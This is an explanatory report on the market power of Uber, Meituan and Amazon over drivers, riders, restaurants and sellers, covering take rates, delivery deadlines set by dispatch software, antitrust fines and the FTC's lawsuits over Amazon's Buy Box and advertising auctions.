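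In a separate test, 174 volunteers checked prices for 30 routes in 17 states at nearly the same moment. The median gap between the highest and lowest groups of prices on a route was 42.4%. The organisation had first published 49.8% and corrected it after Uber identified mistakes by three volunteers. Uber and Lyft deny using personal data to set base fares, and some of the results fit that denial. In Phoenix, 18 volunteers who checked an Uber ride in the same minute saw base fares of about $55 to $60. After discounts, the prices ranged from $41.21 to $56.96. Both companies acknowledge that they personalise discounts, and much of the difference between passengers' prices may come from who is offered a discount.

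Drivers' pay can rise even when the take rate does. Consumer Reports cites figures from Gridwise, which compiles drivers' data, showing that average prices on Uber and Lyft rose 9.6% in 2025 while drivers' hourly pay rose 3.6%, slightly more than inflation (2.7%). But Ocampo (2025) reports in *Unpacking Uber & Lyft's Predatory 'Take Rates'*, a fact sheet for the National Employment Law Project, that the average Uber driver's weekly earnings fell from $531 in 2023 to $513 in 2024. Over 2024 and 2025, passengers' payments grew much faster than drivers' earnings, and the companies kept most of the difference.

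### Insurance, discounts and weekly averages

Uber puts its own share of US fares at around 20%, less than half of most outside estimates. Nearly all of this disagreement is about insurance. US states require Uber to insure passengers and drivers during a ride, and Uber subtracts the cost before it calculates its share. *20% of Your Uber Fare Actually Goes to Insurance Alone* (Ismail, 2026) reports Gridwise's estimate that insurance takes 21% of the average fare. Subtracting that from the 44% in the Oregon data leaves 23%, close to Uber's figure, though Sherman's 50% would still leave nearly 30%. Insurance also explains much of the difference between the American and British results, because British drivers buy their own.

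Sherman replies that insurance is a cost of doing business like any other. Drivers don't get to subtract fuel and repairs before their share is calculated. The 44% figure shows passengers and drivers where the money goes, but the 23% figure is more useful for judging Uber's power over drivers, because a rise in insurance costs would increase the 44% figure even if Uber had no power at all.

A better test is whether Uber passes on a fall in insurance costs. A California law passed in 2025 lowered the cover that ride-hailing companies must carry, and insurance costs per ride in the western US fell by 20.6% in a year. Platform fees there rose by 29.1%, and passengers paid 3.4% more. On a $100 fare with $21 for insurance and $20 for the platform, roughly the national split, insurance would fall by $4.33 and the platform's fee would rise by $5.82, more than the whole saving. In a market with strong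 competition for passengers or drivers, at least some of that saving should have reached them.

The insurance charge is also hard to check. Jalopnik's *Uber's Rising Rideshare Fares Aren't Helping Its Drivers With Inflation* (2026) reports that much of the money goes to Aleka, an insurer that Uber owns, and that drivers' receipts combine insurance with "operational expenses" in one line. Uber says the amount isn't tied to the cost of insuring the particular trip. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, found that about $4.1 billion had moved from Uber's insurance reserves to its unrestricted cash. Uber may have charged more for insurance than its claims required, or it may only have found a cheaper way to guarantee future claims.

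In the UK, Uber began giving drivers a weekly average of its share of fares around the end of 2024. An Uber spokesman said that take rates as high as 47% on single trips disappear when averaged over a week. Averaging does reduce the extremes, but only 46% of drivers in the Oxford audit kept an average of 75% or more of their fares, whereas all of them would have under the old commission.

Uber's weekly figure also subtracts passenger discounts, which Binns and colleagues leave in. Suppose the £20 passenger gets £4 off and the driver still earns £15. Binns and colleagues would count Uber's share as £5, or 25%, while Uber would count it as £1. Uber has the better argument if the aim is to measure power, because it did give up the £4, and firms do that when they fear losing customers. But drivers see only the weekly total, which can hide a trip on which Uber kept more than half the fare.

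### Lyft, a driver shortage and robotaxis

Drivers in the US can run Uber's app and Lyft's at the same time and take whichever offer is better. This outside option is free but not very good, because Uber and Lyft together have about 95% of the US market and Lyft took a larger share of the Oregon fares than Uber did. Lyft has competed by making promises to drivers. In 2024 it guaranteed them 70% of what passengers pay each week "after external fees", which include insurance, so the guarantee is worth much less than it sounds. In 2026 it said it would cap its own fee at 30%.

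Passengers could do more to limit Uber's power by checking both Uber and Lyft before booking. *Do Rideshare Users Comparison Shop?* (2026), the US National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of one of its working papers, compares the two apps' prices for identical trips. Neither is consistently cheaper, and the median difference is only $0.47, but on any given trip the prices differ by an average of $3.50 on a ride costing about $25. A passenger who always took the cheaper ride would save about $1.75 a trip compared with one who picked an app at random. If most passengers checked both, the more expensive app would keep losing the trip, and gaps of that size would be hard to sustain. Many passengers evidently don't check, so competition from Lyft limits Uber's power less than the ease of installing a second app would suggest.

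In November 2026 the pressure came from drivers instead. PYMNTS's *Uber Battles Driver Shortage as Gross Bookings Jump 20%* (2026) reports that Uber had too few drivers to meet strong demand. In *搭Uber要變貴了！執行長證實將減少乘客優惠補貼司機*, a Taiwanese news report, 顏 (2026) writes that profits were below expectations, partly because of rising fuel costs, and that Khosrowshahi was moving money from passenger discounts to driver incentives.

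After several years in which fares had risen faster than drivers' earnings, Uber had to pay more to get enough drivers, the clearest sign so far that its power over them has a limit. How Uber pays also matters, because incentives are easier to withdraw than a higher rate for everyone, and Uber can aim them at the drivers it most needs.

In The Rideshare Guy's *Does Uber Really Take 50%+ from Drivers?*, a driver who had returned to the app in Los Angeles reports completing 788 trips over 30 weeks and earning $42.23 per hour online. He drove only when the bonuses were good, and calculated that Uber lost money on him for the first three months, but not after that. Uber would have had no reason to offer such bonuses to a driver who had never left.

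Robotaxis compete with Uber for passengers and with its drivers for work. In September 2026, *Uber to lay off 3,300 employees as competition with robotaxis grow* (Gunn, 2026) reported that the company was cutting nearly 10% of its staff. An Austin passenger told Consumer Reports that he was taking more rides with Waymo, the leading American robotaxi company, because no driver loses out. Waymo owns the cars it dispatches, so it doesn't need Uber's drivers, and a large fleet could draw away passengers who now open Uber by habit. But Waymo opened to the public in Austin in 2025 through Uber's app. If that arrangement spreads, Uber would still decide which passenger gets which car, and human drivers would compete with robotaxis for the trips it assigns.

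In *Uber's labor crash*, Doctorow (2026) argues that replacing drivers with robots doesn't make financial sense. If so, the driver shortage should keep drivers' pay rising while it lasts. If robotaxis do become cheap, drivers will lose bargaining power to Uber just as its strongest competition in years could weaken its power over the market.

### Minimum pay and the law

New York City's minimum-pay rule, in force since 2019, addresses unpaid waiting by dividing its per-mile and per-minute rates by the share of time drivers spend with passengers. If the basic rates for a trip come to $12 and drivers are busy 60% of the time, the minimum is $20. If the companies let in so many drivers that they are busy only half the time, the minimum rises to $24, so having extra drivers waiting costs the companies money.

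Uber and Lyft responded by locking some drivers out of their apps at quiet times, which keeps drivers' measured share of busy time high. The rule raised drivers' pay per trip, but the companies still decided who could work.

Seattle guarantees drivers minimum pay, but this doesn't limit how much Uber keeps from each fare. Uber blames the rule for its high fares there. The local Drivers Union, in *Taking Seattle for a Ride* (2025), used drivers' tax records for more than 1.4 million trips to show that Uber's average take rose from $4.69 a trip in 2019 to $13.06 in 2024. The union has an interest in this argument, and part of the increase must be insurance. But passengers paid the extra $8.37 a trip and drivers didn't receive it, so driver pay can't fully explain the fares.

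Minimum-pay rules have had other side effects. Consumer Reports notes that tips fell steeply in New York and Seattle, and that Minnesota replaced Minneapolis's rule with a lower statewide minimum. In California, voters approved Proposition 22, which keeps drivers as contractors.

A bill introduced in Congress in 2025, the Empowering App-Based Workers Act, would go further by making platforms disclose their share of each trip and capping that share at 25%. The cap's effect would depend on whether insurance counts towards it. If it does, and insurance takes 21% of the fare, Uber would have 4% left for everything else and would probably raise fares or leave some cities. If it doesn't, the cap would barely constrain Uber.

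The European Union has focused on drivers' legal status and the software that manages their work. Its Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, requires member states to presume that a platform worker is an employee if the facts show that the platform directs and controls the work, unless the platform proves otherwise. Platforms must also tell workers how automated systems affect their pay and the jobs they receive, and a human must make any decision to suspend or dismiss them. The directive does not set minimum pay or a maximum take rate. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law, so its effect on drivers' earnings is still unknown.

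Competition law can work against drivers, because self-employed people who agree on a minimum price may be forming an illegal cartel. The European Commission's 2022 guidelines allow solo self-employed people to bargain collectively if they work through a digital platform, or if they depend on one customer for at least half of their work income. In the US, drivers allege that Uber and Lyft treat them as independent businesses but don't let them set their own fares, according to a 2026 document from Senator Lee's office.

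Some lawyers want to go beyond bargaining rights and use rules on economic dependence, which German and French competition law already contain. These rules can restrain a firm that doesn't dominate its market if a trading partner has no reasonable alternative to it. They seem clearly to cover a driver who gets nearly all of their trips from Uber, but Uber can argue that a rival app on the driver's phone is an alternative. A court would have to decide whether a rival that keeps just as much of the fare counts as a reasonable one.

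## Meituan: a dominant delivery platform challenged by rivals and the state

Meituan, China's largest food delivery company, faces richer rivals, whereas Uber's American rival Lyft is much smaller than Uber. The online retailers Alibaba and JD.com both have far larger sales than Meituan, and in 2025 they spent heavily to win its customers. The Chinese government had already fined Meituan for abusing its dominance and told delivery platforms to ease the pressure on their riders.

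### How the deadlines shrank

When a customer orders lunch, Meituan's software chooses a rider, suggests a route and sets a deadline. 黃 (2020) explains in *外賣騎手血汗生涯突顯市場失靈* that the software first divides a city into small areas where restaurants and customers are close together and roughly balanced in number. Orders usually go out in batches of three or five, according to the Chinese magazine 人物 ("People"). A rider with five orders has ten stops. Each pick-up must come before its delivery, so there are 10!/2⁵, or 113,400, possible sequences, too many for a rider to compare.

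The magazine's investigation, "Delivery Riders, Trapped in the System", appeared in September 2020 after six months of research. Chuang (2020), which published an English translation, counted 3.16 million views through a single link on the social network Weibo. The maximum time allowed for a 3 km delivery fell from an hour in 2016 to 45 minutes in 2017 and 38 minutes in 2018.

Sun Ping, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told the magazine how riders' own efforts contributed to this. Riders who are running late gain time by speeding, jumping red lights or riding against the traffic. Their fast trips then enter the data the software uses to estimate delivery times, which shortens later deadlines for all riders. Suppose a trip takes 35 minutes if the rider obeys traffic laws and 30 minutes if the rider breaks them. Once enough riders do it in 30, the software treats 30 minutes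 as normal, and a rider who obeys the law is five minutes late.

The evidence for this loop is mostly interviews, but Sina Online's *Delivery rider's solution* (2020) reports that the average delivery across the industry took 10 minutes less in 2019 than three years earlier. Better routes or more riders would also have shortened deliveries. The report attributes the pressure on riders to fierce competition between platforms. Meituan and its main rival, Ele.me, were competing for customers, and this made riders' conditions worse.

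Late deliveries were expensive for riders. Progressive International (2020) describes a seven-minute grace period and a tolerance of five failures in every 100 orders. The Jakarta Post (2021) reports that Meituan's app wrongly recorded one rider's meal delivery as late and automatically took half his earnings.

Riders' pay also fell. According to 黃, they could earn more than 10,000 yuan a month in the early years, but by 2020 even those who pushed themselves averaged nearly 6,000. People still kept joining, because the work needs little more than an electric bike. This could mean that riders had few better options, which would give the platforms power over pay, or simply that a well-paid job with almost no entry requirements attracted many people.

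### Exclusive contracts and the 2021 fine

Meituan relied on more than good dispatch to keep its lead. In October 2021 China's State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) fined it 3.442 billion yuan, about $534 million, for forcing restaurants to work only with Meituan, a practice known in China as "choose one from two". According to SAMR figures reported by Marketing-Interactive, Meituan's share of food delivery orders rose from 62.4% in 2018 to 68.5% in 2020.

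Han, van Opstal and colleagues (2021) summarise the reasoning of the regulator, SAMR, in *China’s antitrust enforcer fines food delivery platform US$534 million for exclusivity arrangements*. Chinese law presumes that a firm with half the market is dominant. SAMR also counted Meituan's control over search rankings as evidence of dominance, along with its data on restaurants and customers, which a restaurant could not easily take elsewhere.

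Control over allocation was also central to the abuse. Restaurants that accepted exclusivity got more visibility, priority in delivery and a larger delivery area, while those that refused paid higher commissions. From 2018 Meituan ran a system that checked whether its restaurants had registered with rivals. It could push restaurants that had broken the agreement down the search results, keep their deposits or close their pages. Meituan collected 1.29 billion yuan in deposits from 1.6 million merchants, or about 800 yuan each.

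Restaurant exclusivity protects the leading platform by making other apps less useful to diners. If a diner's favourite noodle shop is only on Meituan, the diner has less reason to open Ele.me, and every other restaurant then loses more by leaving Meituan. Meituan would not have needed to enforce exclusivity if its dispatch software had been enough to protect its position.

The fine was 3% of Meituan's domestic sales in 2020, near the bottom of the legal range of 1% to 10%. Meituan also had to return the deposits, improve its commission system and submit compliance reports for three years, as Caixin Global (2021) reported. Its market share hardly changed. Eastland (2026), in *美团被撞了一下腰*, cites outside estimates of 65% to 67% for Meituan in 2024, 30% to 33% for Ele.me, and 2% to 3% for all other platforms.

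In July 2021 the government turned to riders' conditions. SAMR and six other agencies told platforms not to judge riders by "the strictest algorithm", and to relax deadlines by basing targets on mid-range performance instead. In separate guidance that month, the government asked platforms to consult workers' representatives on the rules and algorithms for allocating orders and setting piece rates, and to publish the results. Regulations on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, require firms that dispatch work by software to protect workers' rights when they allocate orders, calculate pay, set hours and impose penalties. On paper, these protections go further than any that Uber's American drivers have nationally. But none of these rules sets a minimum time that riders must be allowed for a delivery, so how much time they get depends on the platforms and on how hard officials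 push them.

### The subsidy war

Meituan loses money on delivery itself. Eastland's breakdown of the 2021 accounts shows a loss of about 1 yuan on each of 14.4 billion deliveries, because fees from customers and restaurants didn't cover the cost of riders. Commissions and advertising earned a profit of about 1.40 yuan per order, leaving a net profit of roughly 0.43 yuan. The same customers also used the app to book hotels and restaurant tables, a business with a 43% profit margin. A rival would therefore have to lose money on billions of deliveries before it knew whether it could earn the money back in the same way.

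JD.com took that risk in February 2025, when it started delivering meals. Alibaba already owned Ele.me, and that spring it added instant delivery to Taobao, its main shopping app, as Taobao Shangou. All three companies then subsidized customers' orders. On 12 July 2025 Meituan announced more than 150 million orders in a day, compared with an average of about 39 million a day in 2021. Alibaba reported a peak of 120 million in August. These totals include groceries and other goods as well as meals.

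央视新闻's *外卖平台，不得如此“补贴”！* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster, calculates from the delivery companies' accounts that they spent an extra 156.8 billion yuan (more than $20 billion) on marketing in the last nine months of 2025. The subsidy war wiped out about 173 billion yuan of profit over the year, as much as the whole industry had earned in five years at its best.

Sources disagree on how much of the market Meituan lost. Eastland reports that its share fell below 50%. 每日经济新闻's *补贴泡沫出清后增长超预期 美团三季报验证高质量修复成色* (2026) reports that it kept more than 50% of orders and 60% of their value even when subsidies peaked, though the article follows Meituan's own view of events closely. Either way, Meituan lost roughly 15 percentage points of orders within months, after holding about two-thirds of the market for years. Much of the loss was in low-priced orders. Its rivals' discounts mostly brought in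 orders for inexpensive tea drinks, and by late 2026 Meituan still had more than 70% of orders on which the customer paid over 30 yuan.

Profits fell much further than market share. 财联社's *外卖平台“内卷式竞争”加速退场 美团、淘宝、京东外卖达成五项共识* (2026) reports that Meituan went from an operating profit of 36.8 billion yuan in 2024 to an operating loss of 25.0 billion in 2025. The JD.com division that includes food delivery lost 46.6 billion yuan, compared with 2.9 billion the year before.

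Meituan began to recover as the discounts shrank. Its core local business, which covers food delivery, hotels and in-store services, lost 2.0 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2026. In the third quarter it made 5.7 billion, compared with a loss of 14.1 billion a year earlier, according to 凤凰网's *美团Q3营收1156亿超预期，调整后净利18.5亿扭亏但略逊预期* (2026). The company as a whole is still far less profitable than before the price war, with an operating margin of 2.4% that quarter, down from 12.3% in early 2025.

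When three platforms competed for orders, restaurants often got worse terms. 北京商报's *叫停“倒贴抢市场” 外卖新规剑指平台内卷* (2026) describes a 2025 order listed at 42.90 yuan. The restaurant covered 27.90 of the discount, the platform covered 14.99, and the customer paid 0.01. In a case that Beijing's market regulator publicised, a restaurant received 1.25 yuan for dumplings priced at 18. Restaurants that stayed out of the promotions lost their visibility in the apps, and their orders collapsed.

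This fits the theory of competitive bottlenecks. Restaurants could list on all three apps, but each app still decided which restaurants its customers saw. Competition from JD.com and Alibaba weakened Meituan but did not reduce delivery platforms' power over restaurants.

### The inquiry of 2026

In January 2026 the office of the State Council's commission on monopoly and unfair competition opened an inquiry into competition in food delivery. Its main findings were that platforms had used their financial strength to grab market share, dragged restaurants into subsidy schemes and caused irrational competition (戴, 2026, *我国将规范外卖平台补贴行为 征求意见稿出台*). The inquiry led to ten draft rules, which SAMR published on 17 June, rather than a new fine for dominance. The consultation closed a month later, and no final version appears to have followed by early December.

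The draft would ban sales below cost and large, long-running subsidies that restrict competition. Platforms could not use traffic or algorithms to push restaurants into promotions, or make restaurants and riders bear the cost. They would also have to publish the sources and amounts of their subsidies. The ban on using algorithms to pressure restaurants directly addresses what hurt them in 2025. But the limits on subsidies could hinder entrants, which use subsidies to get diners to try a second app. Meituan backed the draft the day it came out, as 每日经济新闻's *美团：坚决拥护国家规范外卖平台补贴行为* (2026) reported. JD.com and Alibaba also backed it, having lost a great deal of money themselves.

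Officials have shown in the freight market that they can move money from a platform to its workers. *市场监管总局“反内卷”半年报* (陈 2026) reports that SAMR made the freight app Huolala stop using algorithms to push down haulage rates. Huolala's average commission fell from about 11% to 9%, which the regulator expects to save drivers more than 1.3 billion yuan a year. It is not yet clear whether those savings will last, since a platform can make up for a lower commission with other charges, as Uber Eats did in Jersey City.

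Riders gained from the subsidy war in at least one way that restaurants didn't. In December 2025 每日经济新闻 reported that Meituan and Taobao Shangou were offering up to 3,000 yuan to riders in parts of Beijing who switched platforms. More orders meant that the platforms needed more riders, and competition for workers should produce such bonuses. But the bonuses were local, and one academic quoted by 北京商报 says the platforms also shortened delivery times during the war, which pushed riders to speed. The government had told the platforms to relax deadlines five years earlier, but the pressure on riders apparently remained.

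In June 2026 the three companies agreed with Beijing's regulator to set reasonable delivery times and stop competing over minutes. In August they said they would stop the delivery clock at red lights in the city. This small change addresses the central part of the loop that Sun described, because a rider gains much less by jumping a light if the wait doesn't count. A national injury insurance scheme for riders has applied since July, and Meituan's managers said it had raised their cost per order in the third quarter. Meituan says it is also extending pension subsidies nationwide, according to 每日经济新闻's *美团2026年三季报* (2026).

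### Who could afford to challenge Meituan

There is a good case that Meituan's position was contestable. It had a larger rider network, more data and years of dispatch experience, yet it lost its profits within months of JD.com's arrival, as diners switched platforms for cheap tea. The 2021 ruling probably helped, though it had little visible effect for three years. If Meituan had still been able to punish restaurants for joining a rival, JD.com would have found it much harder to sign them up.

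For years Meituan's only serious competitor was Ele.me, and all other platforms together had 2% or 3% of the market. Even with riders, restaurants and a wealthy owner, Ele.me got no more than about a third of orders in that period. Its position improved when Alibaba promoted delivery to Taobao's shoppers and paid for enormous discounts. Because both happened at once, the evidence can't separate the effect of Taobao's audience from that of the discounts, but a start-up would have had neither the audience nor the money.

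JD.com also can't recover the tens of billions of yuan it lost in 2025, so its entry doesn't fit the free entry and exit of Baumol's contestable markets. It doesn't seem to have entered for the profits in delivery, which were thin. In Eastland's account, the companies are competing for instant retail, the delivery of goods such as a bottle of vinegar within minutes. Online sales of goods had stalled at about 27% of Chinese retail spending in 2024, and a company with riders nearby could win purchases that ordinary online shops can't. JD.com and Alibaba also had their own shopping businesses to defend.

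The evidence fits better with the view that only firms with another large platform could contest Meituan's position. That protects restaurants and riders less than the constant threat of entry in Baumol's theory would. Meituan's challengers entered when its growth threatened their own markets, and a restaurant paying a high commission can't count on that happening again.

The state could change this in either direction. In September 2026 regulators began investigating a Meituan unit and three other companies over hotel booking, as AsiaOne's *China investigates Meituan and Alibaba units for suspected antitrust violations* (2026) and the industry's trade association reported. Hotels were part of the high-margin business that let Meituan absorb its delivery losses, so a ruling against the unit could weaken Meituan more than the 2021 fine did. The draft subsidy rules could instead protect it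 from new competitors, because they say platforms should pay for subsidies from lawful sources such as their own operating profits. Alibaba and JD.com can draw on profits from shopping, but a new delivery company funded by investors might not be allowed to subsidize its way into the market as they did.

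## Amazon: choosing which seller gets the sale

Unlike Meituan, which punished restaurants that joined rival apps, Amazon lets its sellers sell anywhere. But its software checks their prices on other websites, and a seller that charges less elsewhere can lose most of its sales on Amazon. US and German competition authorities have objected, the US one mainly because it thinks shoppers pay too much, and the German one mainly because it thinks sellers may earn too little.

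### One button for many sellers

When several sellers offer the same phone charger, Amazon lists them on one product page, and an algorithm chooses one of them for the Featured Offer, long known as the Buy Box. That seller gets the "Add to Cart" and "Buy Now" buttons. To buy from anyone else, a shopper has to open a separate list. Amazon also sells goods itself, so it competes with other sellers for the buttons. In the second quarter of 2023, it accounted for 40% of the units sold on its site.

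The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, is suing Amazon over how it treats sellers. According to the FTC's *Complaint* (2023), nearly 98% of Amazon's sales go through the Featured Offer, and Amazon's own staff recognise that a seller's sales "tank" without it. The 98% overstates the algorithm's influence, because it includes sales of products with only one seller and sales to shoppers who would have picked the same offer anyway.

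Amazon doesn't publish the formula. The known inputs are the price, the speed and reliability of delivery, whether Amazon stores and ships the product, and the price of the same item on other websites. Having Amazon store and ship the product matters largely because of Prime, Amazon's subscription with fast, free delivery. The FTC alleges that Amazon requires sellers to use this service for their products to qualify for Prime.

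Lee and Musolff (2023), in *Entry Into Two-Sided Markets Shaped By Platform-Guided Search*, estimate that 34% of Amazon shoppers consider only the recommended offer. A seller whose offer isn't recommended can't win those shoppers, but can still win some of the others. They combined data on Amazon's sales and recommendations with a structural model, a set of equations describing how shoppers choose, how the algorithm picks an offer and when sellers decide to enter.

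Lee and Musolff estimate that when an offer becomes 1% more expensive, its chance of being featured by Amazon's algorithm falls by about a fifth, an elasticity of −20. This makes demand more sensitive to each seller's price, changing its elasticity from −8 to −11. The most profitable price therefore falls from 8/7 of a seller's costs to 11/10. For a product that costs 80 to supply, it falls from 91.43 to 88.

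These findings favour Amazon, because recommendations in the model strengthen price competition and lead more shoppers to buy. *Price Stability and Improved Buyer Utility with Presentation Design*, by Friedler, Fu and colleagues, adds some theoretical support. It shows that when every seller is equally easy to inspect, no price is stable, because each seller always gains by undercutting the rest. A platform that makes some sellers easier to find than others can steady prices and leave buyers better off.

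But Lee and Musolff studied competition among sellers on Amazon, whereas much of the legal dispute is about prices elsewhere.

### How Amazon's fees reach other shops

Suppose a seller charges 100 for a lamp on Amazon, pays 40 in fees and keeps 60. On its own website, selling costs are only 10% of the price, so if it charges 85 there, it keeps 76.50. The customer saves 15 and the seller keeps 16.50 more than on Amazon.

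Now suppose Amazon's software finds the price of 85 on the seller's own site and takes away the Featured Offer. Say the lamp costs 40 to make, and the seller had been selling 100 a month on Amazon and 50 on its own site. Without the Featured Offer, its Amazon sales fall to 10 and its monthly profit is 10 × 20 + 50 × 36.50 = 2,025. If it raises its own-site price to 100, it sells only 20 lamps there, but it regains the Featured Offer and earns 100 × 20 + 20 × 50 = 3,000. So it charges 100 on both sites. If Amazon later raises its fees by 5 and the seller passes the increase on, the price rises to 105 on both, although selling on its own site costs hardly any more than before.

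A rival marketplace could charge sellers 10% instead of 40%, but sellers can't safely pass on the saving as lower prices, just as they can't on their own sites. Shoppers therefore have little reason to switch. This reduces the share of customers who would follow a seller elsewhere, which is used to calculate the highest fee a platform can charge. A shopper's AI agent could compare the sites automatically, though Amazon has blocked outside agents from its store.

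The seller could also close the gap by cutting its Amazon price to 85. If the fees stayed at 40, that would leave a profit of 5 a lamp, so this seller wouldn't do it. A seller that paid lower fees, or sold mostly elsewhere, might. The same rule can therefore lower prices on Amazon or raise them on other sites, depending on the seller. The Phoenix Center, a US think tank, has published a model in which demoting high-priced offers sends shoppers to more efficient sellers. The model is a fair description of what happens when sellers respond by cutting their Amazon price, but it doesn't fit the lamp seller.

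In 2021, Amazon emailed the seller of the Ripple Rug, a cat toy, to say that its software had found the toy cheaper elsewhere and that the toy would no longer appear in the Buy Box.

Amazon's contracts originally barred sellers from offering lower prices elsewhere. Amazon dropped the ban in Europe after regulators there began investigating, and in the US in 2019 after a senator called for antitrust scrutiny. *Price Fixing* (Rhodes, 2026) reports the FTC's claim that Amazon has also disqualified sellers from the Buy Box for charging less elsewhere since 2015. If so, the software penalty began four years before the US contract ban ended and continued afterward. The FTC quotes an internal Amazon warning that dropping the clause while keeping other tactics would look like "a trick". It also alleges that especially important sellers still have a version of the clause in their contracts and can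 be removed from Amazon altogether.

### Amazon's own brands in search

Amazon chooses the Featured Offer from among sellers of one product, but its search results rank different products against each other. Amazon also sells its own brands, such as Amazon Basics, so it could rank its own products above better ones, as the FTC alleges it does.

Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2023), in *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, tested whether Amazon favors its own brands in the searches of real shoppers. Participants installed a browser extension that recorded their searches and each product's position and characteristics. The study found that Amazon's brands ranked higher than other products with similar recorded characteristics. They got, for free, 30% to 60% of the extra prominence that other sellers pay for when they sponsor a product.

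*Amazon Self-preferencing in the Shadow of the Digital Markets Act* (Waldfogel, 2024) uses a much larger sample of more than 8 million search results, collected from 22 of Amazon's national sites with 100 common search terms. Amazon's own products appeared 24 positions higher on average than other products with the same basic characteristics. Shoppers may simply like familiar brands, so Waldfogel made the same comparison for 142 other popular brands and found that Amazon's advantage was large relative to theirs.

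Neither study settles whether Amazon is cheating. Waldfogel points out that a platform's own products may differ from others in ways the data don't capture. If Amazon's batteries arrive sooner or customers return fewer of them, a ranking that served shoppers well would also put them higher. The result also depends on what researchers measure. Another team measured each offer's visibility across all of Amazon, rather than its position in particular searches, and found almost no evidence of self-preferencing in three national stores.

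The same team also surveyed shoppers, and most said they wouldn't change how they shop on Amazon even if somebody proved that it favoured its own products. That matters more for Amazon's power than the exact size of the bias. The risk of losing users gives a platform a reason to keep its results unbiased, and Amazon seems to face little of that risk.

### What sellers pay, and what they pay for

The FTC's 2023 complaint alleges that Amazon takes close to half of every dollar from a typical seller that uses its delivery service. It quotes one seller who wrote, "we have nowhere else to go and Amazon knows it."

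The commission alone is much less than half of the price. In Germany it is commonly around 15%, according to *A Bee in the Bundeskartellamt's Bonnet*, a Wolters Kluwer legal blog post about the German case. If American rates are similar, most of what sellers pay Amazon is for delivery and advertising.

Amazon's 50% isn't comparable with Uber's share of a fare, because it includes storing, packing and shipping, which a seller would otherwise have to do itself or buy from another firm. But if another firm would ship a parcel for 5 and Amazon charges 7, a seller may still choose Amazon, because only Amazon's delivery makes the product eligible for Prime. The seller is then paying 5 for delivery and 2 for a better position.

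Sellers who advertise on Amazon are paying for position on the page. If every seller of phone chargers buys adverts, they can't all be at the top, and each may end up paying to stay roughly where it was. Amazon's advertising revenue was $68.6 billion in 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Faces Billions in Penalties From Potential FTC Ad Suit* (2026), though that includes video adverts and adverts on other websites.

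Amazon (2026) has a reasonable argument for selling positions. Its early search results favoured products with many good reviews and purchases, so older products stayed on top and better new ones couldn't get started. In its example, adverts introduced shoppers searching for phone charging cables to portable batteries. Freelancers who start with no reviews have the same problem, and an advert is one way around it. But the FTC alleges that Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, told executives to accept more irrelevant adverts, which Amazon calls "defects", because the revenue outweighed the harm to shoppers.

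On 31 August 2026 the FTC and 22 states filed a second lawsuit against Amazon, over how it prices these adverts. PPC Land's *FTC and 22 states sue Amazon* stresses that this is a consumer protection case about whether Amazon misled advertisers, not an antitrust case.

Amazon told sellers that it ran a second-price auction for adverts. If one seller bids 2.00 for a click and the next highest bid is 1.20, the winner pays 1.21. Sellers can safely bid what a click is worth to them because the next highest bid determines the price. The FTC alleges that from 2019 Amazon secretly added a "soft reserve price", calculated by its own software, which could raise the price in this example from 1.21 to 1.90 or the full 2.00. In a document the FTC quotes, Amazon refers to an "invented auction participant". Winners of the main type of advert paid their full bid between 30% and 40% of the time in 2021, 70%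 in 2022 and about 80% in 2024.

Amazon replies that advertisers judge adverts by results and don't need to know the details of the auction. It says that the average price per click, adjusted for inflation, stayed flat from 2019 to 2024, while the share of clicks that led to a sale grew 24% from 2021 to 2025. It also says that average winning bids fell by half between 2019 and 2025, and attributes these results to choosing relevant adverts over those with high bids. About 92% of adverts shown don't come from the highest bidder.

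The fall in bids could also support the FTC. If bids halved while the price per click hardly changed, winners' discount on their bids must have shrunk. That would happen if sellers slowly worked out that they were paying what they bid and lowered their bids. But the average winning bid would also fall if Amazon chose more relevant adverts from lower bidders, and the published averages can't distinguish between the two explanations.

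A seller's advertising bill can also rise while the price per click stays flat. Suppose an advertised sale used to cost a seller 10 in clicks and now costs 8 because of better matching. If one in five of its sales used to come through adverts, the seller spent an average of 2 on advertising per sale. If adverts now take up so much of the page that half its sales come through them, it spends an average of 4, twice as much, even though each advertised sale costs less.

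Law360's *FTC Claims Amazon Inflated Ad Auction Prices By 250%*, a legal news report from November 2026, describes a newer allegation that Amazon raised advertising prices by as much as 250% to bring in an extra $87 million worldwide. The increase must have been narrow or brief, because $87 million is little more than a thousandth of Amazon's annual advertising revenue.

*Amazon's Monopoly Problem Is Growing* (Knox 2026, *The American Prospect*) reports sellers' complaints that Amazon's fees and policies have become even worse in the three years since the first lawsuit. Independent sellers' share of Amazon's sales has nonetheless grown over time. Amazon has no reason to drive them out, since it earns fees on every sale they make. Sellers keep joining despite high fees, but the FTC's account of the pricing rule suggests that many have nowhere better to go, because the rule stops a cheaper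 marketplace from using its low fees to win customers.

### The FTC's case and Amazon's defence

The FTC and 17 states filed the first lawsuit in September 2023. They accuse Amazon of illegally protecting monopolies in two markets, one for "online superstores", where people shop for many kinds of goods, and one for the marketplace services that sellers buy. The case centers on the penalties for lower prices elsewhere and the link between Prime and Amazon's delivery service. The FTC argues that a rival needs many shoppers or sellers to get started, and that each practice stops it from getting them.

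Two other allegations concern Amazon's own prices. The first is that an algorithm copies other shops' price changes to the penny, up and down. A shop that cuts its price then gains no sales and earns less on each one, so it has little reason to cut. The FTC says Jeff Wilke, then the head of Amazon's consumer business, aimed to avoid a "perfectly competitive market". The second is that another algorithm, Project Nessie, raised Amazon's prices on products where other shops were likely to follow, and kept them there once they had. The FTC puts Amazon's extra profit from Nessie at more than $1 billion, and alleges that Amazon switched it off when outside scrutiny was high.

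The FTC estimates that Amazon's pricing rules cost American shoppers more than $11 billion a year, or roughly $80 a household. To know whether this is right, the court needs a convincing estimate of what sellers would charge on other sites if they didn't fear losing the Featured Offer. Some, like the lamp seller, would charge less, and others would keep the same price everywhere for simplicity.

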